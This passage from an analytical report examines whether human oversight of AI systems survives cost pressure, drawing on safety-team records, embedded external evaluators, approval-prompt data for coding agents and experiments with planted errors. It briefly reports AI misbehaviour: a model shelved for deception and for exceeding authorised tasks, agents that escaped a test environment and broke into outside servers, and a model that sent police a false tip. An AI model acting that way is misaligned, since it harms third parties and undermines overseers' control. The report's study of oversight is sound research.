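| Meat inspection | Government inspection of each carcass | Department of Agriculture | Plant can't sell the meat | Inspectors' and workers' unions | Inspector stayed, with less time per carcass |
| Nursing homes | 3.48 hours of care per resident per day; a nurse at all hours | Medicare agency and states | Fines or lost payments, had it taken effect | Unions, residents' groups | Struck down, then repealed |
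| Two mammogram readers | Two readings (professional standard) | Screening programmes | No fixed penalty | Radiologists | Partly replaced in a trial, with good results |
| DSA appeals | Supervision by qualified staff; no purely automated decisions | European Commission, national regulators | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue | Users' and digital rights groups | In force; human share unknown |
| Meta's product reviews | A privacy review before launch | Outside assessor, FTC | Civil penalties | FTC | Reviews stayed; people left most of them |

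The rules that held, those for pilots, nurses and nuclear operators, all require people to be present in numbers an outsider can check. The meat, DSA and Meta rules require an activity, such as inspection, supervision or review, and leave the organisation some freedom to decide how much of that work a person does. A court can limit that freedom, but the meat inspectors ended up with far less time per bird even after winning their case.

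Rules also seem to last longer when someone with a stake in them can go to court, as California's nurses did. Meta's reviewers had no comparable union, and users would rarely know that a person had stopped reviewing a feature. The pilots' rule has the further advantage that anyone who wants to remove a pilot must first show that flying will be as safe. The MASAI trial met a similar burden of proof for mammograms.

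Cost may explain as much as these other factors about why some staffing rules held and others gave way. Four licensed operators are a small expense for a nuclear plant, and a second pilot is a small part of the cost of a long flight. In a nursing home, care staff are the main expense. Companies have less reason to fight a rule that requires few people relative to the money at stake.

These eight cases were chosen because they are well documented and differ in useful ways, not at random. Their features also tend to occur together, so eight cases can't show which feature matters most. A rule's survival also doesn't prove that it is useful. Arkansas still required firemen on some freight trains in the 1960s, even though diesel engines had no fire to tend, and the Supreme Court let the law stand in 1968.

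## Public records: AI developers' promises of safety staff and review

AI developers face hardly any staffing rules of this kind. No American statute sets a minimum number of safety researchers, so outsiders mostly have to judge the companies by their own promises. Few of these promises are precise enough to check, but one of OpenAI's included a number.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI didn't give the promise a dollar value, but while the team was using a chip, the company couldn't use it to train or run a product.

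About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company then disbanded the team, ten months into the four years, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people.

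OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't yet broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, the team was on track until OpenAI disbanded it.

The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so keeping it would also have taken a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI therefore refused to provide the chips when they would have taken the largest share of its compute.

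Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced this term and would change it. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began, but Leike's public complaint of "struggling for compute" makes the main claim fairly convincing. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

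### Teams that companies broke up

According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the Superalignment team into its broader research, so some of the team's 25 members may have gone on doing similar work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development rather than on theories about future ones. That may have been a sincere change of view. But the team had already lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute, and after May it had no budget.

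Many safety researchers left OpenAI altogether. By August 2024, co-founder John Schulman and at least seven others had gone, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI remained. OpenAI didn't publish its own count.

OpenAI reorganised twice more. In October 2024, as Miles Brundage was leaving, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people. That team's job was mainly to explain and promote the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence of how carefully OpenAI checks its models.

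Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, eight months after Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team. The Information reported that most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. A good argument for such moves is that a researcher who sits with the product team hears about problems early and can fix them. But the researcher's manager may also be responsible for launching the product on time, much as the quality director at NASA's Marshall center reported to the person developing the hardware.

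### Stopping a release and unplugging a test

AI companies have also made some sacrifices for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

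This is better evidence of working oversight than a headcount, because someone used their power to stop a product. OpenAI hasn't said what it lost by the decision. Its customers still had the previous model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay probably lasted only weeks. A deceptive model that ignores instructions might also have sold badly. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety meant giving up a year's lead.

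In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This probably makes testing less realistic, because agents that will work on the open web now have to be tested elsewhere. But Anthropic was responding to an embarrassing failure rather than keeping an earlier promise, and it can restore the access at any time.

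Both companies also reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Slower training could cost a company much more than one delayed release, but the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts of how much they slowed.

### Changing the promise

A company can rewrite a safety promise that it finds too hard to keep. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued.

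OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets out which dangers OpenAI tests for and which safeguards it requires. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such adjustment. It also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

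Neither company broke its policy by doing this, and anyone who checks either company's conduct against its current policy may find that it complied. Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a pause by one careful company could let a careless one take the lead. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment that lapses under competition gives little protection against pressure to cut costs.

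Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. The law makes these changes easier to notice but does not prevent them.

Anthropic's new policy also added regular published reports on the risks of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. The old promise to pause would have demanded much more of Anthropic if the company had kept it, but it had no such outside check.

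### Outside reviewers move in

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a model shortly before its release. OpenAI had given them early versions since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing firm Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo says final testing couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it, as OpenAI hired the firm for this kind of work in November.

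The outside evaluator METR gained more access to AI developers during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its first attempt, a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they got company equipment and desks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

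The terms differ in what reviewers can see and what the company can keep out of print:

| Arrangement | What reviewers see | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Approves what METR discloses; can leave silently |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Can veto or redact; did neither |
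| METR inside Anthropic, 2026 | Employee-like access | No veto; can redact non-public information, though METR may disclose that it did |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The "silent exit" in the pilot presumably let a company withdraw without METR telling anyone, so the public would never learn if a fifth company had joined and left. The veto in the second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made small edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

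Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the redactions it can still require as narrow. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

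METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that a lot of evidence is missing but can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December 2026, the chair of a British parliamentary committee noted that Anthropic had declined to share the unredacted report and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Confidential access would answer Anthropic's stated objection, so the company's reply will be informative.

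METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing such a finding can embarrass a company, but METR has no power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic decides whether to act on METR's human review.

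The review is also small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and included some fifteen interviews. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, a review team of fixed size has half as much time to assess the same amount of progress.

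*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties. It took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But the point about revocation seems right. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. No law appears to require either Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangement, so presumably each company can end its own or let it lapse.

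Anthropic's reputation would suffer somewhat if it went back on its commitment, because it made that commitment public and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. METR could also withdraw and explain why, although confidentiality terms might limit what it could say.

Another difficulty, according to Cotra, is that the companies don't yet make standard, checkable claims about safety. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but there is no settled method for evaluating whether a model might try to escape human control, so even unlimited access would leave a lot to the evaluator's judgment.

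### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

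The three disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

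The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule that the three researchers broke, and companies do need to protect secrets. Its agreement with METR six weeks later suggests that it wasn't trying to end outside review, though it could also have wanted all contact to go through channels it controls. The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. According to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026), the letter warned of a chilling effect. A researcher who is unsure what the rules allow may well decide to tell METR less.

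### Headcounts, budgets and refusals

TikTok has to tell the EU how many people moderate its posts, but no AI developer has a comparable duty to report how many people test its models or what budget and compute they get. METR looked at internal headcount data while estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing, but a single reviewer's access to that data doesn't let the public track staffing from year to year.

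Refusals of safety staff's requests are even harder for the public to see. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned that safety tests had stopped a release. If executives at some company had instead refused safety staff's request for a delay, the model would have come out on time and looked like any other launch. The public record probably makes safety staff look more powerful than they are, because companies have more reason to announce the releases they stop than the objections they reject. The public learned about the rejected requests for chips at OpenAI only because several people risked their jobs or their shares to describe them.

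## Usage data and experiments: how people oversee AI agents

A company can keep its reviewers and their power to refuse, and still lose most of its oversight if the reviewers stop paying attention. Staffing records can't show whether this has happened. Some of the best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a user, because the agent's developer can log every time the user approves, rejects or interrupts an action.

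### 97% approved

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

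That figure is weak evidence that users approve commands without reading them. If five of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfectly careful user still approves 99.5% of all commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan can be unsuitable in many more ways than a routine command can, so the two rates would probably differ even if people read both with equal care.

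A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

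Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, but 17% is still a very low starting point. Some of the decline during sessions may also occur because testers who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the later responses.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the same test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

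Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. However, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with approval prompts switched off, so for many users the alternative to auto mode wasn't careful review.

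The company also had commercial reasons for the change. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

### Approving and interrupting

An agent that needs approval has to wait when its user is away, while a monitored agent keeps working unless someone interrupts it. Approval is therefore better for irreversible actions, provided that the user reads the prompt. For long jobs with mistakes that are easy to reverse, monitoring is better, and it lets the user judge the direction of the work instead of one command at a time.

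In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company looked at how users move between the two. It used logs from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. For privacy reasons, researchers couldn't read the records themselves, so Claude classified such things as the difficulty of a task and whether a person was involved. The Claude Code logs show users changing their habits with experience:

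| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action go ahead automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and start monitoring instead. This could be sensible delegation. Someone who has watched an agent run the same tests 500 times learns almost nothing from the next approval prompt. A supervisor should also intervene less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

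People can also delegate selectively. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but personally reviews each item when the work affects other teams.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than Anthropic suggests. A new user can correct the agent when an approval prompt appears, but a user who has switched off those prompts has to interrupt it to make the same correction. In about a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

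The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only those who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. They may have trusted agents more from the start.

The logs also can't show whether anyone is watching. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, although the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

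People seemed to be involved in 87% of the actions that customers' own agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so most of the approvals that users gave up probably gave them little protection.

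Anthropic concludes that lawmakers shouldn't require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. That advice suits its business, but its results on approval prompts support it. Those results don't show that monitoring agents works any better than approving each action. Testing that would require planting errors in the work of agents that experienced users are monitoring, and counting how many the users stop in time.

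### A software company doubles its output

Employers can also overwhelm reviewers by increasing the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they become part of the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

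Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

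| For every 100 pull requests before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviews than before, including about two-thirds more with comments, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

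The decline in human review seems to have come more from a shortage of time than from reviewers taking AI-written code less seriously. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. Managers also contributed to the decline, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

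To check whether the code got worse, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which undo a change after it has become part of the product. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. If human reviewers had been catching many serious bugs that show up quickly, reviewing a smaller share of changes should have led to more reverts. The result is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and suggests that some of the earlier review caught very little.

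But engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole causes no reverts, and neither does working code that nobody on the team understands well enough to modify next year. Reverts per developer did rise to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose faster. The data from He and colleagues did not cover incidents, which rose by 40% at Meta as agents did more of the work.

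This was one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers far more organisations but in less depth. It measured human review in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace of AI.

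That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so colleagues were already reviewing their work less often than other people's.

### Experiments with planted errors

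Usage data can show that people review less, but not how many errors they miss. Experiments can measure missed errors because the researchers know where the errors are.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that an automatic check caught in two, and had an error that the check missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

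Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. An employer couldn't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. The time they spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

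The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants caught about 40% of hidden errors both before and after the visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 when the hidden error was in the task immediately after the failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Attention may fade that fast, but 11 tasks is a tiny sample.

Participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

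Nobody in this study checked code written by a person, so some of the missed errors may have been hard to find regardless of who wrote the code. A randomised trial in Pakistan better isolates the effect of bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

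The physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would do better on their own.

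People don't always defer to AI so easily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In another 29, good advice corrected a mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because the 560 include many cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Still, these experts usually kept to their own view, perhaps because they had formed it before seeing the AI's. People who review an agent's finished code often see it before they have formed a view of their own.

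The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Approving an agent's command takes one click, but refusing it usually means working out what the agent should do instead.

Involving people earlier might help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the results alone, so they must supervise the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into steps that users can inspect and change. The 16 users found errors that, according to the researchers, a review at the end would have missed. But the researchers were testing their own agent, and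 a short session can't show whether people would still inspect each step after a month.

### Inattention instead of layoffs

Managers decided to cut content moderators' jobs, and those layoffs at least changed the headcount. Users of coding agents reduce their own attention a few seconds at a time, and nobody has to announce it. The record may still look like complete oversight because it shows a person's click for every action.

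Users of agents have a better reason to be careful than platforms do, since they may lose their own work if something goes wrong. Shavell's theory of liability would predict that users take more care. We can't tell from Anthropic's testers whether they do, because the testers had nothing to lose.

Attention is also much easier to restore than a dismissed team. A user can read the next prompt carefully, but a platform that wants its Tigrinya reviewers back has to find and train new ones. Skill may be harder to recover than attention. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding was getting rusty because AI now wrote everything.

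Inattention can also lead managers to cut oversight. Once a company sees from its logs that people approve nearly everything, it has a good argument for removing the approval step. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Anthropic made such a decision when it changed the default. By Anthropic's own figures, the change made users safer, but most users will now see far fewer of the commands that the classifier wrongly allows.

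### Can a human oversight rule do harm?

These results raise a problem for laws that require a person to oversee an AI system. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, so the requirement doesn't fix a flawed algorithm. It does make the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. The requirement could therefore help an agency introduce a system it would otherwise have had to reject.

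Approval prompts could have the same effect. If an agent deletes a company's database, the log may show that an employee approved the command. The employee then looks responsible, even if the command appeared in the sixtieth prompt of the session and few people would have noticed the danger.

Green would replace this kind of rule with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

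The best reply is that people often fail at oversight because they have too little time or support, and organisations can change that. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says it may be wrong to assume that operators can do the job, and recommends that organisations give them fair working conditions and enough time for review. There is some evidence that people can do the job well. Programmers in the coding experiment caught nearly twice as many hidden errors after seeing their results, and Swedish radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

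Green could answer that organisations under cost pressure are unlikely to provide such conditions for long, and that a weak rule still makes a bad system look acceptable in the meantime. The history of content moderation lends this answer some support. But his proposal would still allow human review, provided an agency has evidence that the review works before relying on it. The EU supervisor's advice could help an agency produce that evidence.

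Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provided roughly this kind of evidence, and it showed that the existing review worked badly. Anthropic then chose the replacement itself. Green's second stage, public approval, applies to government agencies, and there is no equivalent for a private company that changes a coding tool's default settings.

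## Designing oversight of AI agents that lasts

A company can decide in advance what will happen to human review as its agents do more work, rather than leave the decision to a manager who is short of money. Most safeguards researchers propose resemble arrangements in older industries, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

### Staff tied to volume

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and its rules send 2% of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 4,000 cases take 200 hours. A reviewer with five productive hours a day can handle 100 of them, so the company needs 40 reviewers. Then the agents' work grows eightfold:

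| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Cases for a person (2%) | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Hours of review at 3 minutes each | 200 | 1,600 |
| Reviewers needed | 40 | 320 |

If the company keeps only 40 reviewers, they can either examine 4,000 cases properly (0.25% of all actions) or spend 22.5 seconds on each of the 32,000 cases, about as long as moderators at Cognizant's Phoenix site spent.

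The company could prevent this by tying the number of reviewers to the number of agent actions, with one reviewer for every 5,000 daily actions. California set a similar ratio for nurses, and hospitals that had too few hired more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company would have to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

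If a reviewer costs $320 a day, 40 reviewers for 200,000 daily agent actions cost 6.4 cents per action. That figure stays the same if staffing grows in proportion to volume, so the company can build it into its prices. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and review could eventually cost more than the action itself. Recruitment is also a limit, because hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while the amount to review can grow at a compound rate (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

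A limit on each reviewer's load is easier to evade than a ratio, because the company can send a smaller share of actions to reviewers. If it cut that share from 2% to 0.25%, 40 reviewers could stay within their limit despite the larger volume.

Sending fewer actions for human review can also be the right decision. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until reliability reaches 20%. When this reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and chose mostly difficult actions, so the percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers. But the model shows how a rule that looks cautious can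 let more dangerous actions through. A company could reduce both problems by writing down which actions must always go to a person, such as payments above a set amount, and requiring approval from outside the team to change the list.

### Actions that wait

A stricter safeguard is to hold an agent's action until a reviewer is free to check it. An airline can't legally fly a large jet without a second pilot, so it has a strong reason to employ enough pilots. If agents had to wait for reviewers, a shortage of reviewers would delay work, and managers notice delays much sooner than careless review.

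The delays could be severe. With 32,000 cases arriving each day and 40 reviewers, the backlog would grow daily by 28,000 cases, which is seven days' work for the whole team. *ZeroGate* (2026) notes that reordering such a queue can't stop it growing. The company has to accept fewer cases or add capacity.

Waiting for approval delays an agent less if it can do other work in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that tracks which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another and pauses only those that depend on the missing approval. An agent waiting for permission to email customers could still correct the company's website. The paper recommends this because a bottleneck would tempt organisations to reduce what people review.

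Many users of coding agents already let them act without waiting for approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used the company's coding agent, Codex, let it run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, that permission leaves little for a person to approve.

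Someone other than the person who is waiting should therefore control the switch. The company should also avoid a timeout that approves an action when nobody answers, because it would apply most often when reviewers are busiest. In an emergency, such as a cyberattack, waiting may do more harm than a wrong action. An agent could then act at once, as long as a person can reverse the action.

### A separate budget and reporting line

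Reviewers who hold up work will annoy the managers who want it finished, so they shouldn't depend on those managers for money or promotion. NASA gave its safety staff only part of this independence after Challenger, because the programmes they checked still paid most of them.

For agents, a separate line could mean a head of review who answers to the board and has a budget that rises with the number of actions the agents take. A fixed budget wouldn't be enough, as TD Bank's flat budget showed. The reviewers also need powers of their own. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing an agent's access to tools, undoing staged actions and switching to manual work.

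Separation requires extra managers, and reviewers in another department hear about new uses of agents later and understand them less well. A company can also undermine this separation by appointing a head of review who sees reviewers mainly as an expense. At Meta, for example, job protection for the chief privacy officer for product didn't preserve the company's human reviews.

### Published figures

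The Digital Services Act made TikTok publish its staff numbers, so outsiders know that its moderators per EU user fell by more than half. Publishing the numbers didn't stop the fall, but it gave regulators and journalists something specific to ask about.

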